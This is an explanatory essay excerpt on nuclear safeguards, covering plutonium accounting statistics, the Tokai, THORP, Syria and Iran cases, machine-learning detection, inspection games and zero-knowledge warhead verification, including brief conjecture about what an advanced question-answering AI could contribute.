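The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity. Dividing 8 by 3.29 gives a standard deviation (σ) of about 2.4 kg. The table shows how quickly the probability of detection falls when σ is larger and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5 per cent.

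| Standard deviation of MUF | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |
| 4 kg | 64% | 13 kg |
| 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 20 kg | 11% | 66 kg |
| 75 kg | 6% | 247 kg |

Large plants are near the bottom of the table. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula to a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel contains roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, and the accepted measurement uncertainty was 1 per cent, or 80 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a detectable loss of 263 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports Miller's published figure as 246 kg, which implies a throughput nearer 7.5 tonnes. Both figures are more than 30 significant quantities. To reach the 8 kg goal from a yearly balance, the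 plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as airport passengers have done since 2001. This would not work at a large plant. With a standard deviation of 75 kg, an inspectorate could have a 95 per cent chance of catching an 8 kg loss only by setting the threshold so low that the alarm also went off in 94 per cent of years with no loss. Kuperman and colleagues note that operators may ignore alarms that are too frequent, or even switch the system off.

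The IAEA responded by adopting a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what existing instruments could detect. Lyman found that this term had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. The standard for measurement uncertainty at reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001.

Miller's calculation covers only the accounts. To steal 30 bombs' worth of plutonium unnoticed, someone would also have to get it out of a heavily shielded building with cameras and seals. A report for the National Nuclear Security Administration (2012) acknowledges that it is difficult to meet the IAEA's goal at large plants with accounts alone, and recommends other checks as well. But a reprocessing plant has far too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all.

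### Tokai and THORP

Two disputes at Tokai, a nuclear complex north-east of Tokyo, show how long an innocent discrepancy can last. The first involved a MOX fuel plant that opened in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, and by 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. According to Lyman, the operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory had built an instrument to measure the powder from outside, with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg on a measurement of 69 kg. Even if the instrument had located all the missing plutonium in the gloveboxes, inspectors could not have ruled out the loss of a significant quantity.

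The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994, then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the amount of material unaccounted for to less than 10 kg.

The second dispute concerned Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Two months later it cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). In the revised accounts, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the cladding and 29 kg had decayed into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these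 amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

The IAEA confirmed that the plant had measured its past waste transfers badly. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* quotes the agency's director general as saying that it "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any material. That is plausible, because the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes in all, and a persistent error of 1 per cent could explain the remaining 59 kg. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not show whether it had ever existed.

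The missing material at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, had leaked from a pipe. The pipe, which fed one of the tanks where the plant measured its incoming fuel solution, cracked some time before the end of August 2004 and broke completely around mid-January 2005. By April, 83 cubic metres of solution had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. It contained around 160 kg of plutonium according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, or 190 kg according to Lyman.

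The accounts eventually revealed the leak. Sellafield's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, before any safety instrument had alerted the operators. According to a US Department of Energy summary of the accident, managers ordered a camera inspection because of accounting discrepancies and signs of a leak into one of the cell's sumps (pits that collect spilled liquid). But the staff took months to notice the loss of at least 20 significant quantities, and more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

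Lyman points out that in 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards inspectorate, described THORP's rapid accounting system as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said that its accounts provided overall balances and were not designed to track material quickly. Nobody at THORP was trying to hide anything, so a deliberate diversion of the same size could have been harder to detect.

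### Closing the books more often

One of Miller's remedies was to close the balance every week. A plant that processes 7.5 tonnes a year handles about 144 kg a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.4 kg, below the required 2.4 kg. An abrupt loss of 8 kg would then stand out. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so near-real-time accounting estimates the stock in the tanks while the plant keeps running. Its sensitivity depends on how good those estimates are.

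A slow loss is still hard to detect. A loss of 8 kg spread evenly over a year is about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly error. If the weekly errors were all random, they would partly cancel, and their yearly total would have a standard deviation of about 10 kg. If they all came from one badly calibrated instrument, the standard deviation would again be 75 kg.

Barker, Hargreaves and colleagues, in *Safeguards modeling for studies of pyroprocessing input accountancy*, applied frequent balances to a simulated plant that separates spent fuel electrically in molten salt. The plant processed 25 tonnes of fuel a year and balanced its accounts every 30 days. The standard deviation for plutonium was about 2.1 kg, just within the 2.42 kg that they give as the IAEA's limit, and larger plants did worse. The simulation also assumes a fast new way of measuring incoming fuel with a gamma-ray beam,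 which would need a more powerful source than any that exists. In eight of the twelve simulated months, the plutonium discrepancy was over 200 grams even though nothing was missing, and under one reading of American rules, each of those months would require an investigation.

Inspectors can get more out of frequent balances by analysing them as a sequence. If the operator overestimates the closing stock by 1 kg one week, that week's MUF comes out 1 kg too low and the next week's 1 kg too high. A table called a covariance matrix, written Σ, records how large the errors are and how they are linked. Suppose the inspector also knew how much a diverter would take each week, a list of amounts written M. The best possible test would then raise an alarm when the weighted sum

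Z = Mᵀ Σ⁻¹ MUF

exceeded a threshold. The formula compares the observed discrepancies with the pattern that the loss should produce, after allowing for the errors. But no diverter supplies that pattern in advance. Shoman and colleagues describe a workaround called GEMUF, which uses the observed discrepancies themselves as an estimate of the pattern. One version averages each discrepancy with those of nearby weeks, which reduces the noise but distorts the estimate slightly. Another method converts the sequence into standardised steps and watches for a trend.

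Sandia publishes these tests in a free software package, so a potential diverter can study them as easily as an inspector can, but Sandia restricts access to many of its detailed plant models.

### Process monitoring and machine learning

Process monitoring uses data that the plant collects anyway, such as tank levels, temperatures and flow rates, to check that it is running as declared. At THORP these data contained a clear warning of a broken pipe three months before anyone acted. Investigators later dated the final break from records of a rapid rise in liquid level and cell temperature.

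Such data have been difficult to turn into reliable alarms. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Power of Priors* reports mixed results from attempts to combine process monitoring with accounting. Machine-learning algorithms can learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, but those trained without labelled examples of losses have struggled because measurement errors hide the signal. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, found that machine learning could reduce the need for expensive laboratory samples, but only with particular sensor calibrations and a particular experimental set-up.

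*Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2025) presents a system meant to deal with the noise. A neural network compresses the stream of sensor readings into a short summary, then uses the summary to predict the next reading from every sensor. A large gap between prediction and measurement counts as a possible loss. A second AI model, which can interpret images and text, uses a diagram of the plant to rank the suspicious sensors from upstream to downstream and find where the loss began. Huang and colleagues report that the system identified losses unlike any in its training data. But all of the data came from Sandia's simulations, which may lack the dirty sensors and undocumented repairs of a real plant.

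Researchers have also used real equipment, though less often to study the problem of missing plutonium. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201* (2025) describes an algorithm that detected deliberate disturbances at a small research reactor, which has no bulk material to account for. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* is more relevant because it uses vibration and sound from three sensors near machinery that chops nuclear fuel at Idaho National Laboratory. These signals could help confirm when the machinery was running, but not how much plutonium passed through it.

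Any detector can catch more if allowed to raise more alarms, so comparisons between detectors mean little unless the alarm rate is fixed. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) fixes the alarm rate in its design and evaluates detectors on a simulator and on a real plant. According to its acknowledgements, AI systems wrote and revised the analysis software, and the author then reviewed and verified their work.

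### Inspection games

Someone diverting nuclear material may know the statistical test for losses and plan around it, but ordinary statistics treats losses as accidental. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed much of the theory of inspection games, in which the inspector and the diverter are opponents who each choose a strategy.

In the accounting version of the game, the diverter decides how to spread a total loss over the year, and the inspector chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose the inspector announces a simple test that adds up the year's discrepancies and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Each missing kilogram adds the same amount to the total no matter when it disappears, so the diverter cannot lower the chance of detection by changing the timing, even knowing the test in advance.

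If the errors follow the standard model and the diverter can choose the schedule for removing material, no test guarantees a higher detection probability than the simple total for the year. A more elaborate test can do better against a particular schedule, but it does worse against others, and a diverter who knows the test can choose one of those. The total is available only at the end of the year, so frequent balances are still useful for catching abrupt losses early.

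An inspectorate can sometimes do better still by announcing a strategy, as an invented example shows. A state gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 from a detected one, and gets 0 if it complies. The inspectorate loses 1 by carrying out an inspection, which always detects a violation. It loses 10 from an undetected violation and 2 from a detected one, since even a detected violation does some harm.

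If both sides choose in secret, the only stable outcome has the inspectorate visiting 20 per cent of the time and the state cheating one time in eight. The state cannot settle on always complying, because the inspectorate would then save money by not visiting, and the state would again gain from cheating. The inspectorate's average loss is 1.25.

Now suppose the inspectorate publicly commits to visiting slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, on unpredictable dates. Cheating then has a negative expected value, so the state complies, and the inspectorate loses only the cost of the visits, about 0.2. Inspectors visit about as often as before, but the outcome improves because the binding commitment stops the inspectorate from cutting back once the state complies.

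In this example, how often the inspectorate must visit to deter the state depends heavily on the penalty for being caught. If the penalty were 0.25 instead of 4, the inspectorate would have to visit more than 80 per cent of the time. Lyman complains that the IAEA has been reluctant to escalate unresolved discrepancies into findings that a state has violated its agreement, and has let some remain open for years. A state that expects years of argument over measurement errors may not see an alarm as much of a penalty. The threat is weaker still at a plant like the one in Miller's example, where losing 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 6 per cent.

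The accounting game also assumes the inspector knows how large the measurement errors are. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain that inspectors usually have to estimate the random and systematic errors of each measurement method before calculating detection probabilities. At Tokai's fuel plant, plutonium was building up in the gloveboxes, so the average MUF was not zero even though nobody had taken anything. The theory's guarantee also fails if the operator falsifies the measurements, which is why the IAEA independently checks some of them.

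The simple total is safe to announce because its result does not depend on the diverter's schedule. A neural network has no such guarantee, so the case for publishing a test may not extend to machine-learning detectors. Someone who could study the network might find losses that it misses. Huang and colleagues report that their network performs well on losses absent from its training data, but that is a weaker result than performing well against an opponent who has seen the network.

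### Better measurements

According to the theory, even a superintelligent system could not find a calculation that guarantees better detection than the simple total against a diverter who knows the test, if the measurements, false-alarm rate and total loss stay the same. A better calculation could raise alarms sooner or make better use of process data, but a large improvement in sensitivity would require better measurements.

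Measurements of nuclear material could be much more accurate. Lyman reports that an instrument for measuring plutonium scrap at Tokai had errors of 10 to 50 per cent on heavily contaminated material, compared with an international standard of 4 per cent. A question-answering system might design a better instrument, or predict where powder will collect so that engineers could build equipment that is easier to clean. This is conjecture, and it may be impossible for a working plant to reduce its overall uncertainty thirtyfold, as the 8 kg goal would require on a yearly balance. Publishing the design of a more accurate instrument would mostly help inspectors, since someone diverting material gains little from knowing that the measurements have improved.

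Someone would still have to pay for the equipment, and the operator would have to allow it into the plant. To save money at Rokkasho, the IAEA agreed to share an analytical laboratory with the plant's operator. Lyman criticises this arrangement because it creates opportunities for tampering. The team that designed the safeguards there named "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator as the most important factor in their success. But in 2004 inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant to find large parts of it behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected commercial secrets. The two sides reached an agreement later that year. Accounting doesn't help with a plant that a state has never declared, because inspectors don't know where to go and have no accounts to check.

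## Finding undeclared nuclear sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked only the material Iraq had declared, and found it in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Much of it was at undeclared sites, but some was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near the ones they had been checking.

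Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used large electromagnets, a technique from the American wartime bomb project. Western analysts thought it obsolete and were not looking for it, although the United States had declassified much of the research long before. A defector described the equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, another team found documents on weapon design. When the team refused to hand them back, Iraqi forces held it in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors relied on the defector's account, photographs and documents, and on powers of entry that Iraq had accepted only after losing the Gulf War.

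The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared locations. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule normally required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), so a state could legally finish most of a plant before declaring it. Environmental sampling became routine a few years later, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

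### What each kind of evidence reveals

People who handle uranium or plutonium leave microscopic particles behind, and cleaning seldom removes them all. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it in a sealed bag to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms in a single particle by weight. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms, of which about 90 million would be uranium-235 in natural uranium. If the share of uranium-235 is clearly above the natural 0.7 per cent, someone has enriched the material.

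Samples can also contradict a state's account of its past. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. Samples from 1992 pointed to several occasions, because plutonium gradually decays into americium and the proportions of the two differed from what a single separation would have left. But swipe sampling requires an inspector at the site, and a shoe or a second-hand machine may have carried a particle in from elsewhere.

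Satellites can photograph a site without permission from the country it is in. The best commercial satellites can distinguish objects about 30 cm across, and radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Analysts look for construction, excavated rock, security fences, traffic, and supplies of power and water that seem too large for a site's stated purpose. A series of images is much more useful than a single one because it shows when each change happened. However, satellite images can't show what is happening under an ordinary roof.

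Trade records can show what kind of plant a state is building, but rarely where it is. Enrichment and reprocessing need specialised metals, pumps and machine tools that few companies make. If an exporting country reports a sale that the importing country has not reported, the IAEA can ask where the equipment went. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later.

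Open sources include scientific papers, tenders, company websites, news reports and statements by exiles. The discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows how such sources can be combined with satellite images and inspectors' samples. An exiled opposition group named the site in August 2002, and by December analysts at a Washington institute had published commercial satellite images of it. Inspectors visited in February 2003. Their samples from Iranian sites contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on contaminated parts bought abroad. The IAEA eventually found that most of the evidence supported this explanation, partly by comparing the particles with samples from the supplier country.

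The IAEA's analysts compare all this information with the state's declarations and look for contradictions. The sources are all weak, but they tend to fail for different reasons. Antineutrino detectors add little to a search because they would need to be very large.

### Searching images by machine

A machine-learning system can learn from labelled images to identify particular kinds of buildings or vehicles, or to detect changes between two images of the same place. Related systems can translate technical papers and sort them by subject, or match company names across trade records. An inspectorate with a few analysts and a lot of data would benefit mainly from using these systems to choose what a person should look at first.

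In one of the better-known tests, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network to help analysts search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. They reported in 2017 that the search took 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours by eye, and that both methods were about 90 per cent accurate. The sites were unusually easy to find because they were in the open and followed a few standard layouts, and there were plenty of known examples for training. Secret enrichment plants are few and have no standard appearance, so a network trained on declared plants might learn to find only plants that look like declared ones.

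Even a far better detector would run into the problem of base rates, meaning how common the target is to begin with. Suppose that a country has s hidden sites among N image tiles. The detector raises an alarm on a fraction d of the tiles with a hidden site and on a fraction f of the others. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

d × s ÷ [d × s + f × (N − s)]

Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, or 1.65 million tiles of one square kilometre each. Suppose a country of that size had five hidden sites, and the detector was right 99 per cent of the time both on tiles with a site and on tiles without one. It would find about five real sites (4.95 on average) and raise about 16,500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,300 would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about three in a million.

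Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9997 per cent of these tiles correctly without finding a single site.

The detector would still be useful because it would cut the area to search by a factor of a hundred. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 2,750 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, to cover the country once. A government could manage that, but it could not send inspectors to every alarm, since 16,500 visits is more than five times what the IAEA carries out worldwide in a year.

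More evidence helps a great deal if the errors are independent. The table shows what happens if each tile must pass further checks that are also 99 per cent accurate.

| Checks passed | Real sites remaining | False alarms remaining | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 16,500 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4.90 | 165 | 3% |
| 3 | 4.85 | 1.65 | 75% |

Independent checks are hard to find. Two networks looking at the same picture will probably mistake the same cement works for a nuclear plant, so the second adds less than the table suggests. A radar image or a purchase record is a better second check, although purchase records seldom point to a particular square kilometre. This difficulty is also why investigators usually start from a tip. A defector who names a district reduces N from millions of tiles to a few hundred, and the same 99 per cent detector then raises only a few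 false alarms. The IAEA's commercial images for 2025 fit this pattern, since there were enough to watch chosen places but far too few to search whole countries repeatedly.

The system might design a much better detector, or find links between weak pieces of evidence that people had missed. This is conjecture, but it seems that more knowledge could help here, since most of the data already exist. A claim about where a site is would be harder to check than a detector design. If the system said that a particular valley hid a site, its operators could compare the claim with new images, but someone would normally have to go there to be sure.

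### Syria, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Deir al-Zor, a province in eastern Syria. The following April, American intelligence officials said it had been a reactor. The IAEA had not found it. The American officials had noticed the building in satellite images, but became confident of its purpose only after obtaining photographs taken inside.

Bashar al-Assad's government denied that the building was nuclear, cleared the ruins and built over the site. The IAEA first sought access in 2008 and found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*. Between those dates, it was able to visit the site only once, in June 2008, when inspectors collected particles of processed uranium. By 2011 it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but it couldn't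 be more certain without access to related places.

In 2024 inspectors took samples at three of those places. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that they contained uranium from human activity. Assad fell at the end of 2024, and the new government granted unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it sent the IAEA a letter disclosing nuclear material at an undeclared location, as its foreign minister said in Yeni Şafak's *Syria places 73 tons of uranium under IAEA safeguards*. Syrian and IAEA experts have since begun removing the remains of the reactor from beneath reinforced concrete.

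On 1 September 2026 the IAEA concluded that the building was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The total is about seven significant quantities by the IAEA's planning figures. A week later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a type that was very efficient at producing material for weapons. He added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The board closed the file on 9 September, nineteen years after the bombing.

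Intelligence agencies may have known about the uranium earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had closely monitored a place called "Site 99" for two years. According to two Israeli officials, the Assad government had stored nuclear material from the reactor project there. The IAEA has not named the location where it confirmed the 73 tonnes, so it is unclear whether that location is Site 99.

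Better analysis could perhaps have let the IAEA reach its "very likely" assessment before 2011, but analysis had little to do with the fifteen years of delay that followed. The Syrian case ended because a new government wanted to end it. Within two months of that government's letter, the agency had answers to questions it had been asking since 2008.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (IFEP) to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying, 17 months later, that it "does not know IFEP's exact location". Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

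The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. An agreement signed in Cairo that September let them return to many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and again in September. They have not entered any of the facilities bombed in 2025 since the attacks began that year.

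Before those attacks, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. By mid-November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking the highly enriched uranium, which it normally verifies every month.

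Grossi said in April 2026 that inspectors had sealed about 440 kg of the uranium on their last visit before the war (UN Geneva, 2026). If inspectors find the containers with their seals intact, that could quickly remove much of the doubt about this material. But Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it would never be able to restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made. Any estimate of whether Iran could equip a small secret plant has to account for that gap.

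Satellite images have partly replaced inspections. The IAEA used them to record damage at Natanz and at a heavy-water plant during the 2026 attacks. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and asked to inspect them. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been attacked illegally, and repeated that normal safeguards were impossible in those conditions. The images gave the agency a good reason to visit, but it had no way to get in and find out whether the vehicles were removing uranium, blocking the entrance or clearing rubble.

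Satellite images are even less informative about deep sites. Open-source estimates put parts of a complex called Pickaxe Mountain 80 to 100 metres underground, but according to a think-tank analysis reported by Iran International, satellite images could not reliably establish its depth or internal layout. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private group that specialises in such images, calls it a potential site for rebuilding Iran's centrifuge programme, and outside observers can say little more than that.

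An answerer with the same images might give better odds on what the vehicles were doing, or suggest other places to watch. This is conjecture, and better odds would leave the IAEA in much the same position, because its legal conclusion depends on measured material. Inspectors would still need to open the containers, however well calibrated the odds were. Uranium also emits too little radiation for a satellite to detect. An intelligence service would find the odds more useful, because it can act on probabilities and doesn't have to prove its case to the IAEA's 35-country board.

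A government that learns of an undeclared site might bomb it, which is a serious problem for the view that detection is purely defensive. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes on its facilities, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel's 2025 campaign began the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack, but a government that expects inspection results to be used to choose targets has a reason to refuse inspections. More precise answers about where sites are would strengthen that reason.

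Paying informants creates a similar conflict. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi had to write to Tehran promising that his staff would try to protect confidential information. The reward might produce a tip that narrows the search from millions of tiles to hundreds, but it has also made inspections a little harder to negotiate.

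The dispute has since become more political. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). On 13 November the agency repeated that it could not rule out diversion. It lacks the evidence to do so, and has not said that Iran diverted anything. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", while Grossi proposed a gradual return. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

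### Whether states have learned to hide better

India is the clearest example of a state learning from disclosure. In 1995 American officials used satellite evidence to press India to abandon preparations for a nuclear test, which showed the Indians what the satellites could see. India's tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence, and Indian participants later described how carefully they had worked around the satellites. The United States had also shared satellite intelligence with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War, and David Kay, who led some of the 1991 inspections in Iraq, thought Iraqi officials had learned from it what to conceal.

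In both cases the lesson came from seeing specific intelligence, which reveals more than a general account of how satellites work. Swipe sampling has a more encouraging record, even though the IAEA has published its principles. Iran extensively renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium. Syria removed a whole building, and inspectors still found processed uranium in the soil. Both governments probably had some idea of what the inspectors were looking for. Sampling still worked because processing uranium unavoidably leaves particles behind, just as running a reactor unavoidably produces antineutrinos.

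Fear of attack may have done more than knowledge of detection methods to make states hide their nuclear programmes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi records and interviewed scientists, argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons on a larger scale and more secretly. Tunnels like those at Isfahan protect against bombs as well as cameras, so outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose came first.

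All of this evidence is biased, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody eventually found. A state that read the literature and hid successfully would not be among them. But a hidden plant usually has to be smaller, its builders cannot buy equipment openly, and every additional worker is a possible defector. If published methods force a state to work under these constraints, they slow it down even without exposing it.

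The Indian case suggests that operators of a question-answering system should separate general methods from particular results. Explaining how particle analysis works gives little help to someone who cannot avoid releasing particles. A list of the features that led a detector to flag one building and ignore another would be much more useful to someone designing a building to escape detection. The detector itself would also be much more useful, since anyone who had it could test a design against it before construction.

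## Verifying warheads without revealing their design

Under safeguards, inspectors check that nuclear material stays out of weapons, but disarmament would require them to examine the weapons themselves. If two nuclear-armed states agreed to dismantle a thousand warheads each, inspectors would have to confirm that the objects entering the dismantling plant were real warheads, since the host could otherwise destroy mock-ups and keep the warheads elsewhere. They would have to do this without learning anything about how the warheads were made. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) explain in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* that states treat such details as military secrets and fear that sharing them would weaken their deterrents. Many people also argue that the NPT forbids disclosing these details.

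Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. Even New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian arsenals, verified delivery vehicles rather than warheads, as Vavrek (2017) notes in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. Counting delivery vehicles works for deployed weapons because silos and submarines are easy to count, but it doesn't work for warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement.

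### Attributes, templates and information barriers

One way to test a warhead is the attribute method, in which the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties that a warhead should have and an instrument checks whether the object has them. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, gives the example of checking that an object contains more than a minimum mass of fissile material. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this method from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The method needs no secret reference object, but a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly what it could remove without failing the test.

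The template method instead records a "fingerprint" of the object and compares it with the fingerprint of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This comparison can distinguish types of warhead and confirm that nobody has removed any material. However, a fingerprint detailed enough to do this would also reveal secrets.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, equipment that measures the secret object but displays only a pass or fail result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host needs to be sure that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter that could carry the measurement out of the room. The inspector needs to be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement, and that the host, who usually keeps the equipment between visits, hasn't added a way to turn the light on at will. Taking the equipment apart after the inspection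 might reassure the inspector, but by then the equipment has processed secret data, so the host has good reason to refuse.

A superintelligent question-answering system might design a better information barrier, though this is conjecture. Neither government would want to rely on a chip its own engineers didn't fully understand.

### Cancelling out the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed an inspection that never records the warhead's design. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge protocol proves that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

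Their 2012 paper illustrates it with marbles. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that each pair matches. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the inspector counts equal totals, the bags were equal too, but he can't tell how many marbles came from them. A host with unequal bags could hide the difference by rigging one pair of buckets, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspector would leave that pair uncounted.

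*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes a version that uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors behind it, and fewer neutrons get through where the object absorbs or scatters more of them. The pattern of counts is a radiograph, like a medical X-ray, and would normally reveal the object's structure. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so a detector needs no electronics to record the exposure, and one exposed twice shows the total of both exposures.

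*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) sets out the procedure in detail. The two sides first agree on N_max, the number of bubbles each detector should show after a full exposure with nothing in the way. The host makes the detectors, and the inspector chooses which ones to use and may take others home to check. The host then privately radiographs its warheads and preloads each detector with enough bubbles to make up the difference between N_max and the number that will form during exposure behind the warhead. If N_max is 1,000 and the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles at some position, the host preloads that detector with 700.

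At the inspection, the host presents a reference warhead and one or more other items that it claims are identical, all in closed containers. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the neutrons. The host brings out one set of preloaded detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. Both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments. If the items and preloads all match, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, as it would have with no object there. The inspector could have predicted this result before arriving, so she learns nothing about the design from it. Finally, she picks some detectors for the host to reset under pressure and expose again, which confirms that they work.

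### The odds of cheating

Suppose the host presents one genuine warhead and one fake, and at one position the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles, while the fake lets through enough to make 500. If both preloads are the genuine 700, the fake's total is 1,200 and the inspector catches it. The host does better to prepare one genuine preload of 700 and one fake preload of 500. If the inspector pairs each item with its own preload, both totals are 1,000 and she misses the fake. If she pairs them the other way, the totals are 800 and 1,200, and she catches it.

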